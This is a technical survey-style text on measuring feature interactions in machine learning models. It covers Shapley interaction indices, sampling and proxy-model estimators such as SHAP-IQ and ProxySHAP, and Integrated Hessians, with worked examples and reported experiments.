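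Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should cover nearly all the Taylor terms and allocate each term exactly once, only to the features involved in it. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy these principles, so the principles give no reason to prefer one over the other. The two DeepLIFT rules and DeepSHAP also satisfy them, but the analysis covers these methods only one layer at a time. Across several layers, DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, so its scores cannot always match those of Integrated Gradients.

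They checked the formulas for seven methods on models trained to recognise handwritten digits. The predicted scores were within 0.2% of the actual ones for polynomials and within 3% for a small network with smooth units. However, they used only first- and second-order Taylor terms and made the reference by adding random noise to the input. The approximation would probably be worse for a distant reference such as a black image.

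### Dependence on the output scale

Whether two features interact at all can depend on the units of the output. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert them to a probability p. Suppose each of two features adds 2 to the log-odds. They do not interact in log-odds, but they may interact in probability:

| Log-odds with neither | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
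|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

In the last row, the first feature raises the probability by 0.38, which leaves little room for the second to raise it further before it reaches 1. In the first row, the second feature has more effect because the first has already moved the probability away from 0. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) likewise notes that a logistic regression with an interaction coefficient of zero can still have an interaction in probability.

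*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive or the multiplicative scale, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 with neither feature and 2 with either one alone. With both features, the output must be 3 if there is no additive interaction, but 4 if there is no multiplicative interaction.

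Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, show how often this matters in genetics. They tested whether genetic scores have different effects in men and women for 32 traits in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Of 188 significant interactions, 23% lost significance when the researchers took the logarithm of the trait, and 46% lost it under at least one of the power transformations they tried. For example, a variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimetres to men, who are taller on average, but adds the same amount to the logarithm of everyone's height.

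Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. Fever raises the score of a patient without a cough and lowers the score of a patient with one. No such change can make these two effects equal, so the interaction stays negative, though its size of −8 depends on the scale.

A classifier's interactions can be measured in probability, which may suit someone interested in a patient's risk, or in log-odds, which may suit someone studying how the network combines evidence. The software may set the scale by default. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) notes that some versions of TreeSHAP report scores on the scale the model uses before its final conversion, such as log-odds.

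### Dependence on the reference input

The reference input determines how much of a difference counts as interaction. For a reference patient with fever r and cough s, the symptom function gives the patient with both symptoms an interaction of

−8(1 − r)(1 − s)

and fever a main effect of (1 − r)(5 − 8s). If the reference patient has only a fever, the interaction is 0 and cough has a main effect of −3. If both symptoms are half present in the reference, the interaction is −2 and each main effect is 0.5.

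The rule for removing features can create an interaction in a model that uses only one feature. Take f = x₁ again, with the data in which x₂ always equals x₁. For the input (1, 1), the conditional average gives v(none) = 0.5 and v = 1 when we know either feature or both. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, because the second feature adds no information once we know the first. The Shapley value adds half of this interaction to each feature's main effect of 0.5, which gives the score of 0.25 found earlier. With the marginal average, the interaction is 0.

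## Shapley interaction indices

With two features, as in the symptom example, the two main effects and the interaction add up to the patient's score, so second-order scores need no further rule. With a third feature, the interaction between the other two can depend on whether the third is present. In the majority vote, for example, it is either 1 or −1. A single score for the pair therefore needs a rule for combining the two cases.

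Part of a model's output may depend on three features together. For example, a vault might open only when three people turn their keys, so that the output is 1 with all three keys and 0 otherwise. Because no single key or pair of keys has any effect, the Möbius transform assigns the whole output to the three-way term. An explanation limited to single features and pairs cannot include that term. Shapley interaction indices are rules for dividing such terms among smaller groups of features.

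### The original index

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between features i and j over the sets T of other features that may be present:

I(i, j) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)]

The weights come from random orders, like those of the Shapley value. We treat i and j as a single unit, shuffle it with the other features, and average the interaction between i and j in the presence of the features that come before them. In the majority vote, the third person comes before the pair in half the orders, so the score is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. In the vault, two keys have an interaction of 1 if the third is already turned and 0 if it isn't, so each pair scores 1/2.

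Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace the formula for pairs to Owen, whose work others rediscovered twenty years later. They warn that features with a score of 0 may still interact, because their interactions can cancel on average, as in the majority vote.

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived the index from axioms. The linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms carry over from single features, which keep their Shapley values. A recursive axiom then sets the score of a pair i and j to the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. If the second key of the vault is always turned, the first and third keys share the output of 1 and get 1/2 each. If the second key is never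 turned, they get 0, so the score of the first and second keys is again 1/2.

Fujimoto and colleagues consider this axiom technical and ad hoc, and replace it with one that is easier to defend. If some features have no effect until all of them are present, the group's score must equal the value a single feature would get in its place. If two of the vault's three keys were on one ring, the ring and the third key would share the output equally, so the pair should score 1/2.

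The index is not complete. The Shapley values of the three keys are 1/3 each and already add up to 1, so adding the scores of the three pairs brings the total to 5/2. In the symptom example, the scores are 1, 1 and −8, which add up to −6. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) computes the scores of all groups in majority votes with increasing numbers of voters. The magnitude of the total grew without limit and its sign kept changing, although the output being explained was always 1.

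### Three complete indices

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restore completeness by correcting the lower-order scores. Their n-Shapley values (here n is the size of the largest group that gets a score) keep the original index for groups of that size. At order two, the score of a single feature is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. Each key belongs to two pairs, so it gets

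1/3 − ½ × (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6

The three keys score −1/6 each and the three pairs score 1/2 each, for a total of 1. For higher orders, a sequence of constants called the Bernoulli numbers replaces the factor of −½. If the order equals the number of features, the scores are the Möbius terms.

The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues changes the pair scores instead. Its distinguishing axiom, interaction distribution, says that no part of a larger group's interaction can go to a group below the maximum order. At order two, each single feature gets just its main effect, and everything else goes to the pairs. A pair's score is its average interaction over random orderings of the individual features, measured in the presence of those that come before both members. The third key comes before the other two in a third of the orderings, so each pair of keys scores 1/3 and each single key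 scores 0, which again gives a total of 1.

The Shapley–Taylor index is named after the Taylor series. The multilinear extension of the vault example is x₁x₂x₃. Its mixed derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂, the first two keys, is x₃, which equals t when all three variables equal t. Averaging t from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, the original Shapley interaction index. Shapley–Taylor multiplies t by 2(1 − t) before averaging, as in the remainder term of a Taylor series around the reference input, which gives 1/3.

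Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from KernelSHAP's regression. They add a term for every pair and minimise

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ − Σ φᵢⱼ)²

where the inner sums run over the features and pairs in S, and π is the Shapley kernel. As in KernelSHAP, the fit must be exact when no features or all features are present. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness no longer determine a unique answer once pairs have scores, but Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index with all four properties that also comes from a weighted regression of this kind.

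For the vault, symmetry leaves two unknowns, a score s for each key and p for each pair, with 3s + 3p = 1. The three sets with one key and the three with two keys all have the same weight and an output of 0. The fitted output is s with one key and 2s + p with two, which equals s + 1/3. Faith-Shap therefore minimises

s² + (s + 1/3)²

The best s lies midway between 0 and −1/3, at −1/6, and p is then 1/2. These are the same scores as the n-Shapley values, but the two indices separate as soon as four keys are needed:

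| Keys needed | Shapley–Taylor, key and pair | n-Shapley, key and pair | Faith-Shap, key and pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 1/3 | −1/6 and 1/2 | −1/6 and 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 and 1/6 | −1/4 and 1/3 | −1/5 and 3/10 |
| 10 | 0 and 1/45 | −2/5 and 1/9 | −8/55 and 3/55 |

Every entry gives a total of 1. With ten keys, for example, n-Shapley gives the keys −4 in all and the 45 pairs 5.

### Which scores are easier to read

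The Shapley–Taylor scores look more natural for the vault. A key does nothing alone and scores 0, while a score of −1/6 suggests that turning a key helps to keep the vault shut. Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar complaint about the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃. They expect each feature to have a main effect of 1, but subtracting half the pair scores from the Shapley values makes it negative when c is large. (The paper prints this main effect as 1 − c/3. Its own formula gives 1 − c/6, so c has to exceed 6 rather than 3.)

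The negative scores make sense as part of a fitted formula. Faith-Shap predicts −1/6 for one key, 1/6 for two and 1 for three, so it is never off by more than 1/6. Shapley–Taylor predicts 0, 1/3 and 1. It is off by 1/3 for every pair of keys, which makes its total squared error twice as large. Faith-Shap is therefore better for estimating other outputs by adding up scores, but its individual scores can be misleading in isolation.

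Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley–Taylor scores are the misleading ones. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts p because the two may not cooperate. One would expect scores close to 1 for a person and −p for a pair. The n-Shapley column follows from the definitions above:

| p | Total payoff | Shapley–Taylor, person and pair | n-Shapley, person and pair | Faith-Shap, person and pair |
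|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.95 and −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.1 | 0.95 and −0.19 |

Shapley–Taylor gives everyone an individual score of 0 because one person working alone produces nothing, even though this case is irrelevant to a team of eleven. It then assigns the whole payoff to pairs. At p = 0.1, the pairs appear to cooperate well, and at p = 0.2, every score is 0.

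When all three voters in a majority vote say yes, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each voter 0, while the other two indices give each voter 1/3 and each pair 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the pair scores of 0 unexpected because they see majority as entirely a matter of interaction. However, the vote treats yes and no symmetrically, and its best second-order fit is a straight line from 0 with no yes votes to 1 with three, which has no interaction terms.

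Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the three indices agree if the model has no interactions above the chosen order and v is the marginal average. If v is the conditional average, the features must also be independent. The disagreement therefore matters most for deep networks, in which large groups of features have joint effects of their own, as shown in the comparison of Shapley estimators. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that no interaction method satisfies all the axioms in the literature, so the choice must depend on the purpose. Shapley–Taylor is suited to finding what each feature does alone, relative to the reference input, and Faith-Shap to approximating the model's outputs compactly.

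### Banzhaf interactions

The Banzhaf interaction index weights every set of other features equally instead of using the Shapley weights. LIME's regression gives its single-feature counterpart, the Banzhaf value, when the regression uses equal weights and no penalty. Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, which fits single and pair scores to all 2ⁿ outputs with equal weights and does not require an exact fit to any of them.

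For the vault, Faith-Banzhaf gives an intercept of 1/8, −1/4 for each key and 1/2 for each pair. The fit is off by 1/8 for all eight sets of keys. The scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1, so they are not complete. The index instead satisfies a merging rule for its highest-order scores. If two features are merged so that they always appear together, the merged feature's score must be the sum of their separate scores. A weighted version keeps each feature with a chosen probability, which can be set above one half to keep the altered inputs closer to the original.

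### Cost and sampling

Ten features form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. Exact interaction scores, like exact Shapley values, require the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. Thies and colleagues enumerate the subsets only for up to 25 features, which requires more than 33.5 million outputs.

Sampling each pair separately also takes many model calls. Each sampled set T requires four outputs, so 100 features with 100 samples per pair would take about two million calls. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided this on text by using Integrated Gradients to pick a few influential words and scoring only the pairs among them. This method can miss words that matter only in combination if their contributions to the single-word scores cancel.

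*SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses every sampled model output to estimate the index for every pair. In the formula for I(i, j), an output v(T) has a plus sign if T contains both features or neither, and a minus sign if it contains exactly one. The size of its coefficient depends only on how many features T contains and how many of those belong to the pair. The method can therefore draw random sets, query the model once for each, multiply the output by its coefficient for each pair, and divide by the probability of drawing that set. The average of these values for a pair converges to its index. The same procedure works for larger groups and for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy.

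According to Thies and colleagues, SHAP-IQ is fast but inaccurate because its variance grows with the square of the model's output, even if the output hardly changes between sets. KernelSHAP-IQ extends KernelSHAP's regression to pairs and is more accurate, but it needs enough samples to fit all the pair terms. The shapiq software library, which Thies and colleagues used for their experiments, implements such estimators.

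If v is an average over a dataset, each output also has a sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on functions that alternate between 0 and 1 like the squares of a checkerboard, so that all the chosen features interact as a single group. They estimated each output from 100 to 1,000,000 samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed interactions among smaller groups that had none. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples, but could establish only that a seven-way interaction existed.

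### Sparse Fourier recovery

Language models often have inputs with hundreds of words, and each output takes a full run of the model. *SPEX* (2025) makes such inputs manageable by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It works with Fourier coefficients:

F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(T)

The sum runs over all sets T, with a plus sign when S and T share an even number of features and a minus sign when they share an odd number. In the symptom example, the coefficient of the empty set is the average output, 3. Each symptom has a coefficient of −0.5, and the pair has a coefficient of (0 − 5 − 5 + 2)/4 = −2. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its Banzhaf interaction, which is −8 here. The Shapley indices are weighted sums of Fourier coefficients.

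The Möbius terms would work equally well if the outputs were exact, but they can amplify noise. The term for a group of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so errors of up to ε in each can add up to 1,024ε. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its error is at most ε.

A sparse Fourier transform finds the large coefficients without computing the rest. It queries the model on sets chosen in a regular pattern, which groups the coefficients into bins, and computes the total in each bin from the outputs. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. Comparing the results for shifted versions of the pattern identifies that coefficient, and subtracting it from other bins may isolate more. SPEX modifies a 2014 algorithm of this kind, which failed in its original form on all the problems in the SPEX paper.

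*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method to score interactions among about 1,000 features. By comparison, it puts the limit of an earlier framework for computing several indices at about 20. ProxySPEX itself takes a different route to the coefficients:

1. Remove random sets of words and record the language model's outputs. The number of altered inputs is a multiple of n log₂ n, which is about 660 for 100 features and 10,000 for 1,000.
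2. Fit boosted decision trees that predict the output from the list of words present.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 are enough.
4. Convert these coefficients into interaction scores.

ProxySPEX does not correct for the trees' remaining error. Extracting Fourier coefficients from a tree can also take time that grows as 4 to the power of its depth, so in practice ProxySPEX has to discard many of the coefficients.

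### Fitted proxy models

ProxySHAP (Thies et al., 2026) keeps the boosted trees but computes the interaction scores without the Fourier step. An altered input reaches a given leaf only if certain features are present and certain others are absent. The interaction scores of this yes-or-no rule have a closed form, so ProxySHAP multiplies them by the leaf's prediction and sums the results over all leaves. A pair of features can have a nonzero score only if both occur on the same path from the root to a leaf, so the method skips most pairs when there are many features.

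Like RegressionMSR, the method can correct for the trees' remaining error, but it does so with SHAP-IQ's estimator. With this correction, the scores are exact once the samples include every set. However, the correction's variance can grow in proportion to the number of features for pairs, and to the square of that number for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For medium-sized problems, it helped only with more than 10,000 model calls.

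Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and the other methods tested, often by several orders of magnitude. This held with both small and large numbers of model calls, and ProxySHAP still worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which favours ProxySHAP because it also fits boosted trees. However, its advantage persisted on transformers and graph networks, so this similarity cannot explain all of it.

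The factorised polynomial of Heidari and colleagues can also serve as a proxy for the model, giving pair scores as well as Shapley values. If its output is within ε of the model's for every set of features, each pair score is within 4ε of the correct one, because an interaction combines four outputs. Each pair takes 4(n − 1) evaluations of the polynomial and no further calls to the model. On standard tabular datasets, the method ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy, when the fitting time was spread over groups of similar inputs.

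*TN-SHAP-G* adapts this polynomial to molecules by linking factors only where atoms are bonded. With as few as 50 model calls, the cosine similarity between its single-atom scores and the exact Shapley values was above 0.99. The fitted polynomial then gives the pair scores without more model calls. The polynomial may need many more parameters if distant atoms interact strongly.

### Uses on deep networks

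Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley–Taylor index to a convolutional network that rates film reviews and picked out pairs of words with large interactions from 100 test sentences. In a review that promised fans of detective stories they "won't be disappointed", the interaction for the negation was 0.78 of the total change in the output. In another sentence, which credited other people with a "terrific" effort, the interaction was −0.55. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that the network discounts praise in the third person because reviewers usually write in the first. The negation result is easy to accept, but the explanation of the second result is a guess about one selected sentence.

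Pair scores matter more for models that compare images with text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and outputs a score for how well a picture and a caption match. If the caption mentions a dog, a patch that shows a dog raises the score, but a single attribution for the patch cannot show which word it matched. In 2025, Hubert Baniecki and colleagues introduced FIxLIP, which explains CLIP's output with weighted Banzhaf interactions. The features are the image patches and the pieces of text, and v(S) is the match score when only the patches and text in S are kept.

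Thies and colleagues repeated this experiment to compare estimators. They explained the outputs of two versions of CLIP on 200 captioned photographs from MS COCO, a standard image collection. Each caption had about 10 to 30 pieces of text, and the image and caption together had roughly 60 to 72 features. Sixty features form 1,770 pairs, so a second-order model has 1,831 coefficients, including the intercept. FIxLIP originally estimated these coefficients by linear regression.

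Enumerating 2⁶⁰ sets is infeasible, so there were no exact scores for comparison. Thies and colleagues added features in the order of importance that the explanation implied, then removed them in the same order, and measured the area between the two curves of CLIP's output. They allowed between 1,000 and 100,000 calls to CLIP per explanation. For both versions of CLIP, ProxySHAP without the correction gave a better trade-off between quality and computation than either the original regression or ProxySPEX. The correction made the computation about ten times slower and did not improve the explanations, as one would expect with this many features.

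This test measures whether the estimated interactions identify features that matter to CLIP's output. It doesn't check each pair score, so two explanations could link different words to the same patches and still produce similar curves.

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, tested feature pairs more directly. Their models classify films from a poster and a plot summary, screens of mobile apps from two kinds of image, and tweets from text and a picture. The researchers first selected the most important features of each input with a gradient-based score. They then estimated the Shapley interaction index for pairs with one feature from each input, using random sets of the other features. Removing the highest-scoring pairs harmed the models more than removing the same number of random pairs. This comparison doesn't show how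 much the interaction scores added, because removing features with high individual scores might do as much harm.

A negative interaction score can mean that two features conflict or that they are redundant. Fever and cough, with an interaction of −8, conflict because together they produce a smaller effect than either alone. If a patient with both symptoms scored 5 instead of 2, the interaction would be −5 and the symptoms would be redundant. To distinguish the two cases, Kim, Babiker and colleagues compare the joint effect with the larger of the two separate effects. Their redundancy score is the smaller of these two numbers, or 0 if it is negative, divided by 1 plus the gap between them. With no other features to average over, the redundant symptoms score 5/(1 + 0) = 5, and the conflicting ones score 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5.

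## Integrated Hessians and other derivative-based interaction scores

Shapley interaction indices use only a model's outputs. A neural network also has derivatives, which standard software computes for all features at once, so several methods instead use second derivatives to compute interaction scores for pairs of features. The best known is Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues derived by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output.

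### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

A feature's Integrated Gradients score depends on the input, so it is itself a function of x. In the symptom example, a patient with fever a and cough b gets a fever score of

φ(a, b) = a × (5 − 4b) = 5a − 4ab

For the patient with both symptoms, this is 1. Integrated Gradients can now divide this 1 between the fever and the cough. The derivatives of φ are 5 − 4b for fever and −4a for cough. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) they average 3 and −2, so the fever contributes 3 to its own score and the cough contributes −2. Dividing the cough score in the same way completes the table:

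| Score being explained | Contribution of fever | Contribution of cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Cough | −2 | 3 | 1 |

For two different features i and j, the general formula is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × ∂²f(x' + st(x − x'))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt

Here t is the position on the path in the first Integrated Gradients calculation, and s is the position on the path in the second. At position s, feature i has covered a fraction s of its distance from the reference, which gives the factor s. The factor t comes from the chain rule, because when xⱼ changes slightly, the point a fraction t of the way along the path moves only t times as much. In the symptom example, the mixed derivative is −8 everywhere and st averages 1/4, which gives −2.

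The diagonal cells have an extra term. The score φᵢ contains xᵢ twice, once inside the integral and once in the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ in front of it, so the product rule gives

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ds dt + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ds dt

with both derivatives taken at x' + st(x − x'). For fever, the first term is the average of 5 − 8st, which is 3, and the second is 0.

Every point used in the double integral lies on the straight line from x' to x, so it reduces to a single integral along that line, which takes less computation. If u = st is the position on the line, the second derivative at u has weight u × ln(1/u). This weight is 0 at both ends and largest about 37% of the way from x' to x, so curvature close to the reference or the input contributes little to the score.

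The cells add up to f(x) − f(x'), which is 2 here, a property called interaction completeness. Every feature's score is 0 at the reference input, so by the completeness of Integrated Gradients, row i adds up to φᵢ(x), and the row totals add up to f(x) − f(x'). If a feature has no interactions, its diagonal cell equals its Integrated Gradients score.

Papers differ in how they report the two equal off-diagonal cells for a pair of features. Janizek and colleagues report each cell separately, so fever and cough interact with a strength of −2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the two cells, which gives −4. Anyone comparing numbers across papers should check for this factor of two.

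### The XOR example

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the value of pair scores with exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is on and 0 otherwise. For feature values a and b between 0 and 1, we can write it as a + b − 2ab. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 at the input (0, 0), because the input equals the reference. It gives the same attributions at (1, 1), because the slope for each feature is 1 − 2t along the path, which averages to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1.

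Integrated Hessians distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1). At (0, 0) all four cells are 0, while at (1, 1) the diagonal cells are 0.5 and the off-diagonal cells are −0.5. Each feature raises the output at (1, 1), and their interaction lowers it again. Janizek and colleagues trained a network with a larger output range, in which the corresponding cells were 5.48 and −5.48.

The Hessian at the input alone would not have shown this. The trained network is flat around all four corners, so its gradient and second derivatives are 0 there. Integrating along the path includes the curvature between the corners.

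### ReLU networks and softplus

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, the gradient is constant and every second derivative is 0. The second derivatives do not exist at the kinks where pieces meet, but software returns 0 there too. All the off-diagonal cells of Integrated Hessians are therefore 0, however strongly the features interact.

The diagonal is also wrong. In the same one-input network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises by 1 between the reference 0 and the input 2, but the first-derivative term of the diagonal formula gives 1 + ln 2 (about 1.69). The missing −0.69 comes from the kink at x = 1, where the slope drops from 1 to 0.

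Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus before computing the scores:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βx))

Both versions of the paper by Janizek and colleagues print exp(−βx), which would give a function that falls as x rises. Softplus is close to 0 for very negative x and close to x for very positive x. It differs from ReLU most at x = 0, by 0.69/β. Its second derivative is a bump around 0 with a height of β/4 and an area of 1, so softplus spreads ReLU's sudden change of slope over a short interval. Swapping ReLU for softplus requires no retraining. Janizek and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Dombrowski and others that the swap hardly changes a network's outputs or its first-order attributions.

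A large β keeps the network close to the original but makes the bumps tall and narrow, so a numerical integral can easily miss them. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues derive a bound on the number of points needed, which grows with β². They saw the same tendency in randomly initialised networks with five and ten layers. With a small β, fewer points are needed, but the scores describe a network that differs more from the one in use. In their applications, about 50 points were often enough to bring the sum of the cells close to the correct total, and 300 were always enough.

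### The 2020 experiments

In their 2020 preprint, Janizek and colleagues measured how long each method takes to score every pair of features for 1,000 inputs, using five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features. Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods when there were few features but became faster as the number grew. It uses second derivatives, many of which a graphics processor can compute in parallel, while the other methods run the network separately for each pair. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, with 200 samples, could not finish the 500-feature case, which they estimated would have taken 1,000 hours.

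That comparison is out of date for the Shapley indices, since SHAP-IQ and later methods no longer sample each pair separately.

To test accuracy, they built datasets with known interactions. Each dataset had ten random features, and the label was a weighted sum of terms for 20 of the 45 possible feature pairs. Within a dataset, all the terms had the same form, such as xᵢxⱼ, max(xᵢ, xⱼ) or tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ). A three-layer network learned to predict the label almost perfectly, and they then used each method to rank the pairs.

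Janizek and colleagues tested the ranking with remove-and-retrain, which deletes the features a method ranks as important, retrains the network and measures how much its performance drops. Deleting both features of a pair would also delete their main effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, for example, removing x₁ and x₂ does the most damage although they do not interact. To avoid this, the researchers multiplied the chosen pair's term in the label by random noise. The error rises fastest for a method that finds the largest interactions first.

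Integrated Hessians beat all the heuristic methods, including the Hessian at the input, on all five kinds of interaction, and did about as well as the two Shapley indices tested. According to the preprint's main text, it outperformed every existing method, but a figure caption made an exception for the Shapley interaction index. The 2021 journal version corrected the claim.

The choice of reference input also mattered here. On the dataset of products, averaging the scores over many reference inputs worked better than using a single one, and drawing those inputs from the training data worked best.

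For text, Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers of film reviews on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a small convolutional network (CNN) trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", but most of the CNN's interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". The colour scale runs to 0.4 for DistilBERT and only to 0.0015 for the CNN, so the CNN hardly seems to combine the words at all. This fits their validation accuracy of 91% for DistilBERT and 82% for the CNN, but one sentence cannot explain the whole gap.

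Another sentence shows how saturation can produce interactions. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact positively with one another. DistilBERT already classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.8% confidence, so more negative adjectives could add almost nothing. The positive interactions reflect this ceiling on the output more than anything about the words, and they cancel the attribution that each adjective would have received alone.

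In the strongest practical case, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The drug venetoclax was the most important feature, but its score varied widely between samples, partly because of a strong negative interaction with a second drug, artemisinin. Data from outside the training set confirmed that the two drugs work less well together than expected from their separate effects.

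### Interactions that leak into main effects

Janizek and colleagues interpret a diagonal cell as a feature's main effect, with its interactions subtracted. This interpretation fails in the symptom example, where fever alone raises the score by 5 but its diagonal cell is 3. Integrated Hessians splits the interaction of −8 into four equal parts, putting two in the off-diagonal cells and one in each symptom's diagonal cell, so fever's cell is lowered by 2.

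Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the general rule for products of powers when the reference is all zeros. If the exponents are m₁ and m₂ and their sum is M, the diagonal cells get m₁²/M² and m₂²/M² of the product, and the pair gets 2m₁m₂/M². These fractions are the terms of (m₁ + m₂)² divided by M².

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* uses the function x₁ + x₁x₂² as an example. At the input (1, 1) the output is 2, of which 1 is the main effect of x₁ and 1 is the interaction. The diagonal cell of x₁ gets 1/9 of the interaction on top of its main effect, and the diagonal cell of x₂ gets 4/9. The pair keeps only the remaining 4/9, or 2/9 in each off-diagonal cell. x₂ has no effect by itself, but a reader would conclude from its diagonal cell that it has a substantial one.

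The same paper shows this in a 760-parameter transformer that adds and subtracts whole numbers. A minus sign affects the result only through the number that follows it, yet Integrated Hessians gives the minus sign a main effect.

Leakage happens because the repeated calculation moves both features away from their reference values together. Without a cough, fever would contribute 5 to its own score. Because the cough grows along with the fever, fever contributes only 3, so part of the interaction ends up in fever's own cell. Applying the Shapley value to itself has the same problem, because it puts a quarter of every two-feature interaction in each of the four cells.

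Janizek and colleagues also offer another reading, in which a cell measures how much one feature's value contributes to another feature's score. On this reading, the 3 is correct because it is the fever's contribution to the fever score, which need not equal the effect of fever alone. The objection then applies to the name "main effect" and not to the calculation.

But leakage can also distort the ranking of pairs. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the pair gets only about 2% of the product and the diagonal cell of x₁ gets 98%, although the output is 0 unless both features are present. The remove-and-retrain experiment could not reveal this on the dataset of products, because exactly half of every xᵢxⱼ term leaks and the pairs stay in the right order.

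### Sum of powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two fixes. The simpler one, augmented Integrated Hessians, uses the Möbius transform to compute the main effects and two-feature interactions directly from the model's outputs. It then subtracts them from the model and applies Integrated Hessians only to the remaining interactions, which involve three or more features. For the symptoms, this gives 5, 5 and −8. The method still assigns part of these larger interactions to single features.

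Their other method, sum of powers, also keeps main effects and two-feature interactions intact, but it divides every larger interaction among pairs only. In a product of s features, a pair's share is proportional to the sum of its two exponents:

share of the pair = (mᵢ + mⱼ) / ((s − 1) × M)

The function x₁x₂x₃² at (1, 1, 1) separates the methods, since its whole output of 1 is a three-way interaction:

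| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, plain or augmented | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sum of powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Sum of powers thus relates to Shapley–Taylor as Integrated Gradients relates to the Shapley value. Sum of powers gives more credit to pairs that include x₃, because x₃ has the larger exponent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest using methods of this kind to find strong interactions of one chosen size, and the augmented version to give weight to interactions of all sizes up to a limit.

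Both repairs are less convenient than Integrated Hessians. The augmented version needs the model's output for each feature alone and each pair of features, which is about 125,000 outputs for 500 features. Sum of powers needs Integrated Gradients scores for many sets of present features when the model is not a polynomial.

### Meta-attributions

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Fumagalli and Biecek avoid leakage by holding feature i, whose score they explain, at its actual value. They call i's score when all other features are absent its individual effect. They then add the other features one at a time, record how the score changes, and average over all orders. The average change from adding feature j is the meta-attribution of j to i, which is a Shapley value in a game where the payoff is an attribution instead of a model output.

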